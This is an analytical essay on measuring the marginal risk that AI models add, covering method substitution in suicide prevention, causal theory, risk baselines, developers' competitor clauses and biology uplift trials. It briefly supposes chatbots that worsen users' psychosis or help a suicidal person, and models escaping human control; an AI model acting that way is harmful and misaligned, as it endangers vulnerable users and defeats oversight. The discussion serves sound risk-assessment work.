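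Across 29 restrictions of various poisons, Lim and colleagues found no significant association between the fall in the restricted method and the change in other methods. They concluded that any rise in other methods was coincidental, but their analysis doesn't support a conclusion that strong. According to the legend of their graph, the fitted line predicts the change in the restricted method from the change in the others. Other methods rose and fell for many unrelated reasons, so a line fitted in that direction could be almost flat even if many people had switched methods. Their medians are still hard to reconcile with full replacement, because the restricted methods fell by 1.18 deaths per 100,000 and the other methods also fell slightly.

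More recent work also suggests that some people switch to another method or place, depending on the restriction. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, covered 20 reviews and 179 studies, though they rated 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality. They found some evidence of switching after the change of gas. They also cite an analysis by Lim and colleagues of barriers at bridges and similar sites. Deaths fell by 86 per cent at the sites with barriers and rose by 44 per cent at others nearby, for a net decrease of 28 per cent. These figures imply that the increase at nearby sites offset about two fifths of the deaths prevented.

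Occasionally the replacement seems to have been complete. *Changes in rates of suicide by car exhaust asphyxiation* describes England and Wales after new cars became less toxic in the 1990s. The overall suicide rate fell, but the rate among young people did not change, because another method became more common. In South Korea, an apparent switch between methods was probably not a real one. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* reports that pesticides went from 22 to 7 per cent of suicides after a ban, while another method went from 3 to 15 per cent. But the other method had begun to rise about three years before the ban, and 7 per cent of the people who died by it were 65 or older, compared with 55 per cent for pesticides.

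### From gas to information and conversation

Lim and colleagues note that many suicide attempts are impulsive and that people often give up if their preferred method is unavailable. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for dangerous advice during a crisis may not search the web if it refuses, or may feel differently by the time the search succeeds. Dana, however, has been planning for months and would probably look for another source if one closed, so her $s$ is close to 1.

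Information is also harder to withdraw than gas. Once engineers had converted every house in a street, nobody there could get the old supply back. But people can copy a text endlessly, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. Information can also be harder to find than the old gas, which was already in the kitchen, because a published fact may be on page 40 of a document that the person has never heard of.

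The evidence on whether information itself affects suicide is weak. *Has information on suicide methods provided via the Internet* examined German trends from 2007 to 2015. Deaths by one method nearly tripled, and the long decline in the overall suicide rate had stopped. We would expect this pattern if online information had added deaths instead of only changing the method, but the 2008 financial crisis is another possible explanation, and trends alone can't separate the two.

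When someone wants a plain fact, a website is often as useful as an AI, so the AI's marginal effect depends almost entirely on how many people would have found the website. Conversation is harder to replace. When a step fails, Dana can describe what went wrong and get an answer about her own attempt, which a web page can't give her. Martin could have turned to a notebook, a forum or his sister, but none of them would have treated him as the chatbot did.

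Some alternatives to the chatbot reduce the risk. In the earlier example of a million heavy users, predisposed people had a 3 per cent risk of a psychotic episode with heavy use and a 2 per cent risk without it. That 2 per cent could be an average of 1 per cent for the half who would have talked to their families and 3 per cent for the half who would have brooded alone. Heavy use then adds 2 percentage points for those who would have talked to their families and nothing for the others. If Martin would otherwise have spent those nights talking to his sister, the chatbot's contribution is larger because he had somewhere else to turn.

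### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for deciding how much risk open models add to what exists already. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, compared with existing technology or closed models.
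5. Assess how easily society could defend itself against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The exception was a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. A study of biological risk did not compare open models with information on the internet. A study of personalised scam emails did not examine how well existing email filters would stop them. A study of disinformation showed that models make false content cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably larger. They noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models have increased the risk.

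Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to two threats. They judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities, assuming defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They made that judgment in early 2024, when models were much weaker than today's. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the added risk to be considerable. People had been making such images with Photoshop for years, but open image models made it much easier for people without any skill. This is a good counterexample to the simple availability argument, since a substitute already existed and most people hadn't used it.

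Yet in explaining the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues say that a model "simply duplicate[s]" an existing risk if it provides biological information that is also on Wikipedia. That is true only if the same people would have looked it up there. The framework would be better if its fourth step asked for an estimate of $s$. They do acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

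Since then, developers have made more of these comparisons, and researchers have run trials in which some people have AI and others have only the internet. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. They concluded that releasing it would add little risk. But they could not give every comparison model the same training, and they compared only test scores, though they acknowledged that ease of use might matter too. A model that is easier to use could bring in people who would never have tried the alternative.

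Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still lack a systematic baseline, though their source for this dates from January 2025. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers now use the idea of marginal risk but choose different baselines. Tse and colleagues and the OpenAI researchers both warn that small increases can add up over a series of releases. If each of ten models adds 1 percentage point to the risk left by the one before, the total rises by 10 points, though every developer can say that its own model added only 1 point.

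### When either of two models would have been enough

Suppose two companies offer equally good models. Dana has a 10 per cent chance of success with either and no chance without them, and if one disappeared she would use the other. Removing either model alone changes nothing, but removing both reduces her chance to zero. Each company can truthfully say that its model made no difference, given that the other was available. The companies' shares of the harm therefore add up to zero, whereas the shares in the smoking and alcohol example added up to more than 100 per cent.

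So the answer depends on which decision is being made. If one company withdraws its model while the other stays online, it should expect no effect on Dana. A legislator considering a rule for both companies should count the full 10 points. The order of release matters too, because the first company to release its model could not have argued that the same help was already available from the second.

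If Dana asked both models and each gave her everything she needed, her success was overdetermined, meaning it had two causes that would each have been enough alone. If she asked only one, and the other would have given her the same help, this is preemption, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Most availability arguments concern preemption, since the person never used the substitute. Courts have their own rules for both situations, and philosophers have offered several replies.

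In David Lewis's original theory, one event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. By the time Dana was following the first model's instructions, she had stopped looking for others. Her success depended on following those instructions, and following them depended on the model's reply. Under this theory, the reply was therefore a cause of her success, even though she would have found other instructions without it. Lewis chose not to test his theory against cases like the one in which both models answered, because he had no firm opinion about them.

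Ned Hall argued that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause. The other is production, where the cause brings the effect about through a connected process. The model Dana used helped produce her success, but she would have succeeded without it. On Hall's view, a company can be right that withdrawing its model would have prevented nothing and still be wrong to say that the model played no part.

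Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl test for a cause by holding some of the other facts fixed. If Dana used only the first model, we hold fixed that she never consulted the second. She fails without the first model's reply, so that reply counts as a cause. If she consulted both, their 2005 definition makes each reply a cause, because if the other had been missing, she would have failed without it. Under Halpern's later revision, the two replies together are the cause and each is only a part of it. This fits the arithmetic, in which the 10 points belong only to the two models together.

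## What should the risk of a new AI model be compared with?

Suppose a developer's new model gives Dana a 12 per cent chance of success. She would have had a 1 per cent chance with no AI, 4 per cent with the best model of 2023, 10 per cent with the developer's previous model and 12 per cent with a rival's current one. The new model has added 11, 8, 2 or 0 percentage points, depending on the comparison. All four figures are correct, so a company that reports a low marginal risk tells us very little unless it names the baseline.

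### From no AI to a competitor's model

A no-AI baseline shows how much risk AI as a technology has added. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of each scenario without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert advice, and then estimates how much risk the models add. A no-AI baseline doesn't apply in the same way to the risk of people losing control of an AI system, since that risk did not exist before AI. The baseline will also get harder to observe as fewer people work without AI.

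Developers can instead compare a new model with the technology of a fixed year, so that the baseline stays the same as models improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, includes a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns whether a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

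The developer's own previous model is a convenient baseline, because the company can run the same tests on both and notice a sudden jump in the results. A competitor's model is the natural baseline for judging what a release would change today. This comparison was the basis for the argument that withholding gpt-oss would have kept very little from anyone.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort these options into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They warn that with post-AI baselines, every model may look safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes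 unacceptable. They want developers to name their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it gets too high.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a baseline that includes existing AI systems might count the company's own models or only its competitors'. If it counts the company's own, each release makes the next one look less risky.

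### How small steps add up

Imagine ten releases, each 5 per cent riskier than the one before. The total after ten is

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

or 63 per cent above the starting point. A company that refused any increase above 10 per cent would approve all ten if it compared each model with the last. If it compared them with the starting point, it would stop at the second, which is 10.25 per cent riskier.

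A stricter limit on each release wouldn't solve this, because a developer could take smaller steps more often. Twenty releases, each 2.5 per cent riskier than the last, would raise the risk by 64 per cent. A limit on the increase per year would be harder to get round, but several companies could each add the full amount allowed. If five companies each increased the total risk by 5 per cent a year, with each increase compounding on the others, the total would rise by 28 per cent a year.

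A 63 per cent increase matters more when the initial risk is higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5 per cent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 per cent more from shark attacks. After ten releases, a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster is still tiny, but a chance of one in 100 has risen to about one in 61.

Comparisons with other models can still be useful. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls them potentially valuable for judging the marginal risk of a particular release, but warns that they could easily allow the total risk to grow exponentially. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in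 *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. This rule avoids exponential growth because it allows no increase in risk that could compound from one system to the next.

### What companies have written about their competitors

Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has issued five versions in 2026. The table gives the July 2026 wording for Anthropic, the April 2025 wording for OpenAI, and the wording that Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 for the other four.

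| Company | Framework dated | How other models come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | If the company thinks industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on comparisons with other developers, it must explain them |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
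| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if the harm would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's definition depends on whether the harm would have happened without the model, which lawyers call a but-for test. When two equally good models are available, as in Dana's case, the harm would have happened without one of them, because the other could have been used. Read literally, the definition would therefore make neither model critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

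In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed one such passage, a statement that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But the new version still allowed the company to cite marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it a lower score for this.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" the release, and may lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. However,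 these conditions don't apply at an earlier stage, when OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in judging whether planned safeguards are sufficient.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No new version seems to have appeared by early December.

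Anthropic has changed its policy the most. The 2025 version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. The current version, which Anthropic still listed as in force on 2 December 2026, doesn't include that clause. But the company has also dropped its commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. It now recommends safeguards for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following them alone.

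In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is limited. If it argues that its marginal contribution is limited when industry-wide risk is high, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

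Comparisons with competitors can also make Anthropic's rules stricter. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it promises to match or exceed their risk reduction. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor, when a developer is most tempted to argue that its own model adds little to the existing risk. Anthropic does say it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

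GovAI's reviewers worried in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't follow in practice.

### What a company would have to establish

The developers' argument has force. If a dangerous model is already available with no safeguards, strong safeguards on an equally capable one may protect few people, and they cost money and annoy legitimate users. The argument is probably strongest for security against theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally good one is free to download. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit that comparison with open models for security. They found it less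 clear whether the code permits the same reasoning for other safeguards.

To justify lowering its safeguards, a company would have to show that the other model has the dangerous capability, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If the company were 80 per cent sure of the first, 80 per cent sure of the second given the first, and 80 per cent sure of the third given both, it would have only about a 51 per cent chance of being right about all three.

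Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can be very sure of any of them. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger protections in May 2025 while still unsure whether it had crossed the threshold that required them. A company that can't settle this for its own model will find it harder to settle for a competitor's. Developers may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some safeguards confidential. Both make a competitor's model look more dangerous than it is, which strengthens the case for a company to lower its own safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm an open-weight model could do later, because people can train it further and weaken its protections.

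For deliberate misuse, the third step again depends on substitution. Malicious users would have to know about the less protected model and be able to switch to it easily. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable, since someone like Dana might stick with a famous chatbot even if a little-known one would help her more. The step also requires that the two models together be no more useful than either alone, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely. One model might be good at planning and the other at explaining why a step failed, so a second unguarded model could help even someone who already had the first.

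### Harms that grow with the number of users

Dana might look for the least protected model, but Martin used the chatbot he happened to have. The argument from competitors fails most clearly for users like him.

In the earlier example, heavy use of a chatbot caused 595 extra psychotic episodes a year among a million users. Suppose a second company has another million heavy users of the same kind, and its safeguards prevent all the extra episodes. It then drops those safeguards because the first company has none. Its users now have 595 extra episodes a year too, which doubles the total. The first company's lack of safeguards did not harm these users until the second company copied it. Dropping the safeguards would have made no difference only if the second company's users had been about to move to the first chatbot anyway.

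Williams and colleagues make this point about "AI psychosis", help with suicide attempts and bad health advice. They think it applies even more strongly to models that escape human control. If one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the probability that at least one escapes to 1.99 per cent. This figure doesn't account for any harm the two might do together.

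The competitor clauses mostly concern catastrophic misuse, where it is at least plausible that one model could substitute for another. Williams and colleagues nevertheless fear that safety could erode in two ways, even if companies measure everything correctly. One careless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or each developer could add a small amount of risk until the total was large. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has itself warned of "risk creep".

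### Objections about measurement and objections about ethics

Most of these are measurement problems. A company may misjudge its competitor, overlook users who would not have switched, or lose track of the total risk. Better evidence and a fixed baseline would help. But some critics reject marginal risk as an excuse altogether. They argue that we don't accept "everyone else is doing it" from people who put lives at risk.

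Some critics of marginal risk analysis compare AI developers with a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens carelessly and defends itself by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless. The defence is bad, but a correct marginal analysis would also show this. If each laboratory has an independent 1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic, the second adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk, almost as much as if it were the only one.

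The disagreement is purely ethical only when the marginal risk really is zero, as when two equally good models would each give Dana a 10 per cent chance. One side could say that a company must not help her, whatever others do, and the other that requiring an expensive safeguard is pointless if it protects nobody. No measurement can settle this, because both sides agree about what would happen.

Critics have also argued that, with only three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk can't be tiny compared with the total. Others have calculated that if three developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing the same catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97 per cent, and removing one developer removes about a third of it. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the total is 87.5 per cent and removing one developer lowers it only to 75 per cent, so one developer's marginal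 risk is a seventh of the total. That share could be even smaller if the developers all use similar technology and would fail for the same reason. The critics' argument therefore holds for small, independent risks but not for large or shared ones. Still, a risk of 75 per cent is hardly more acceptable than one of 87.5 per cent, and each company could use the same calculation to justify continuing.

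Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may be unable to prevent those risks, but a government could, and so could all the companies if they coordinated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies compare their models' risks with those of competitors' expected models, every company could act recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

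The coordination objection is partly about measurement, because a company's marginal effect includes its influence on competitors. If one company drops a safeguard and this leads two competitors to do the same, an estimate that assumes their behaviour wouldn't change is too low. The objection is also about ethics, specifically whether a company may go ahead while an agreement that would protect everyone is still possible.

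Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe, since the least careful developers would then set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research or promote the public benefit. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. This argument implies that Anthropic's marginal risk would be negative, rather than just small, compared with a world in which it had stopped. To support that, Anthropic would need evidence of how fast its competitors would move without it and how much its own research reduces the danger.

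## What do controlled trials show about the help AI gives in biology?

Researchers can test whether a model would get someone like Dana further than a search engine would. They recruit people with no training and no harmful intent, give half of them a model and the other half only the internet, and count how many in each group complete the same harmless task. The gain from having the model is called uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the phrase doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity it estimates or the direction of the effect. The biology trials estimate different quantities, which explains some of their apparent disagreement.

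The early trials dealt only with written plans. Two studies from 2024, one by Mouton, Lucas and Guest at the research institute RAND and one by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant difference, but the models tested are long out of date. A much larger trial in the summer of 2025 involved laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts.

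### How the design sets the baseline

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory methods. About four fifths were undergraduates and half studied a biological science. Those who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. So the trial estimates how much AI helps clever students who are new to laboratory work. Experienced biologists would succeed more often without AI, and AI might help them more or less than it helped these students.

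All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI and 76 to work without it, which removes the confounding that arises when people choose whether to use AI.

The control group could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific databases. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the team blocked email and messaging. The AI group had the same resources, plus the current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial therefore measures what AI adds to the internet when nobody else is available to help. If Dana could have phoned a friend who worked in a laboratory, this baseline would be too low for her. Like any trial in which both groups are told to attempt the task, it also leaves out people who would have given up without a model.

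Keeping AI out of the control group is harder than it used to be, because search engines now show AI summaries above their results. If the control group reads those summaries, the trial compares heavy AI use with light use, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks. Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of on the participants' devices and on the network. Four of the 76 people later admitted to occasional AI use, but excluding them didn't change any of the conclusions. With AI blocked, however, the control group's internet was not much like the one most people use.

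Participants attempted five tasks, three of which made up the core of a procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, though with harmless materials. The main endpoint, the outcome by which to judge the trial, was success at all three core tasks, because someone who fails at any of them can't produce a virus. The team registered this choice publicly before work began, which kept them from looking at many outcomes afterwards and reporting the most striking one. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, so the counterfactual is what they would have achieved without AI in 156 hours, not in a year.

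The participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who scored their work did not know which participants had it. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples together. This blinding mattered because the team lowered the threshold for success on one task after the study ended, since the materials they had supplied made the original threshold unrealistic. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have picked a threshold to favour either side.

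The main analysis kept all 153 people in their assigned groups, including the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. If frustrated people had quit one group more readily than the other, comparing only those who stayed would have been misleading.

### The results of the laboratory trial

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it, so some summaries are wrong to say that nobody finished. These nine people did the tasks separately, with materials and equipment that the team supplied, so none of them carried a single project from start to finish.

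The table gives the success rates from the paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account of the trial.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
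| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The closest to significance is in growing cells, where a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about 6 per cent of the time if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the gap was wider (80 per cent with AI against 62.5 per cent without) and statistically significant. But people decide whether to keep attending after they know their group, so comparing only regular attenders can reintroduce the confounding that random assignment removed. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

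Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it. (Active Site's account counts the steps differently and gives 16 of 17.) The steps are not independent, because the same people took part in every task, and anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had already passed the first four. A few capable people could therefore raise the figures for a whole series of steps. A statistical model that takes account of how far each person got gave a probability of 81 to 96 per cent that AI helped, depending on the task. This is decent evidence that AI helped people to make progress, especially at the beginning.

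After seeing how few people had finished, the team also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but a slight hindrance is possible.

The chat logs and surveys may help explain why the benefit wasn't greater. The models gave good instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes about the DNA task. On that task, people with AI made their first request for materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over six weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

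### How large an effect could the trial have found?

With only 4 successes in one group and 5 in the other, the trial can't rule out that AI made a difference. A trial's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and 75 people in each group would have given them 90 per cent power to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than they had expected, and only 6.6 per cent of the control group succeeded, which was too few to compare the groups reliably.

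With five successes in the control group, how many would the AI group have needed for a significant result? By the test the team used, 12 out of 77 would not have been enough, and 13 would. That is a success rate of 17 per cent, or 2.6 times the control group's. Even if the true rate with AI had been exactly 17 per cent, the AI group would have reached 13 only about half the time. For the 80 per cent power that researchers usually want, the true effect must be larger still. Roughly, the two success rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ must satisfy

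$$p_1 - p_0 \approx (1.64 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{76} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{77}}$$

where 1.64 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If $p_0$ is 0.066, the solution is a $p_1$ of about 0.20. The trial could therefore reliably detect a threefold rise in the rate of completion, but nothing much smaller. Hong and colleagues' own calculation is similar. They put the power at 36 per cent if AI doubled the odds of success and 73 per cent if it tripled them.

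By the same formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate, and about 1,200 to detect a 1.42-fold increase. In a trial as small as this one, Active Site says, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio of the success rates would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

Still, the trial is evidence against a large uplift. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in completion runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the AI group. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the people who ran the trial gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. This trial would probably have detected an uplift of that size, and its interval excludes one. The specialists and expert forecasters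 the team surveyed had also predicted a 15-point gain, from 12 per cent to 27, so the result is good evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices less than experts expected. But the trial can't exclude a gain of 6.9 points, which would have roughly doubled the success rate.

A trial can gain statistical power without recruiting thousands of people by using a more sensitive endpoint. More than half the participants managed to grow cells, which made it easier to see a difference between the groups, but growing cells is much further from building a virus than completing all three tasks is. According to METR, the main barrier to running more such trials is the shortage of people who can organise them. METR reports that this trial cost 1.9 million dollars, less than one of the well-known written biology tests, but took four people more than a year to set up and run.

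### Written questions and written protocols

Novices gained far more from AI on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer exercises. The participants were "4.16 times more accurate" with AI than with the internet alone.

That figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5 per cent to just over 17. This is still a large effect, and it appeared in seven of the eight sets. On a test about human pathogens, participants scored 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it. Experts scored 31 per cent, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

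The design is weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without a scientific background did most of the written questions, switching between AI and the internet alone in a fixed order. Each person served as their own control, which removes differences in ability. But someone who learned a concept from a model could have used it in a later control task, which would make the uplift look smaller than it was. Ten people are also too few to represent novices in general, however many questions they answer. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to longer tasks with or without AI.

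The one exception among the eight sets was a long virology problem, on which people scored 58 per cent without AI and 53 per cent with it, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect this meant people only had to read it rather than search for the information. That one paper may therefore have substituted for the help of several leading models. Outside a trial, nobody would give Dana the right paper. The result is also hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and the models refused some requests.

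Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 report on how it tested the model, describes a trial of biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. They had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but already published piece of virology. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than a control group of six who had only the internet. Ten people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In a trial for Anthropic's 2025 card on Claude Opus 4.5, ten people who used that model averaged 5.6, one fewer than the users of its successor, Opus 4.6. But they had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. With groups this small, the extra day or a couple of strong participants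 could easily account for a difference of one failure.

Nobody in any of these groups wrote a protocol free of critical failures, and the best protocol had two. AI improved the protocols, but none would have worked. The improvement could still matter in practice, because a team that can find and correct mistakes is closer to success with two left than with six. In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic attack. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they judged the results to be similar to those of earlier models.

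Trials this small are especially weak evidence that a new model has added no risk. A company trying to show this hopes to find no difference between models, and a small trial usually won't find a statistically significant one. If ten people used each of two models, and five succeeded with the new model but only one with the other, the difference would not be statistically significant. To support a claim of no added risk, a company should decide in advance how large an increase it would tolerate, then run a trial big enough to rule out anything larger.

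### Why the results differ

| | Laboratory work | Written questions | Written protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices | 57 novices | 18 biologists with doctorates |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Mid-2025 | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
| Safeguards | Safety filters off | On | Removed |
| Measure | All three core tasks completed | Correct answers | Critical failures, out of 18 |
| Result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Just over 17% with AI, about 5% without | 4.3 with AI, significantly better than without |

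Novices gained more on written questions than in the laboratory, and neither safeguards nor the age of the models explains the difference. The laboratory participants used models without the filters that block dangerous biology, so if anything they should have had more help. The safeguards were on for the written questions, but nearly 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with them, though some may still have had it. Both trials used mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

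The most plausible explanation is that the tasks differ. A model can answer a written question by itself, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models working alone often did better than the people using them. In a laboratory, a person has to recognise what has gone wrong, describe it and carry out the next step by hand. Novices may not notice when a model's answer is wrong or know what to ask next. They may also get less from the models than more practised users would. Two fifths of the laboratory participants with AI never uploaded a photograph, for instance, though those who uploaded more photographs or used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

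Part of the gap comes from different starting points. AI added about 12 percentage points to scores on the written questions and about 13.5 to the success rate in growing cells. Because the scores started at 5 per cent and the success rate at 55, the first gain is a 3.5-fold increase and the second only a 1.25-fold increase. Comparing "four times as accurate" with "no significant effect" also means comparing the score on a single question with success at three difficult tasks in a row. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the same two studies and concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

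The evidence is mixed on how a user's expertise affects the help they get from AI. The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. But several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this could be an illusion, because people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. A laboratory trial with experts would help settle the question. METR wants researchers to start designing such trials now, although experts are harder to recruit than students and success at original research is harder to define.

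Newer models may well give more help than those of mid-2025. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone averaged 41 per cent on the test about human pathogens. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored at least 48 per cent on a 2026 release of that test, and the company's own model, Beam, scored 61 per cent. But the laboratory trial is a reason not to read too much into such scores. Before it began, o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting in their own specialties, yet the novices who could use it did little better than those who couldn't.

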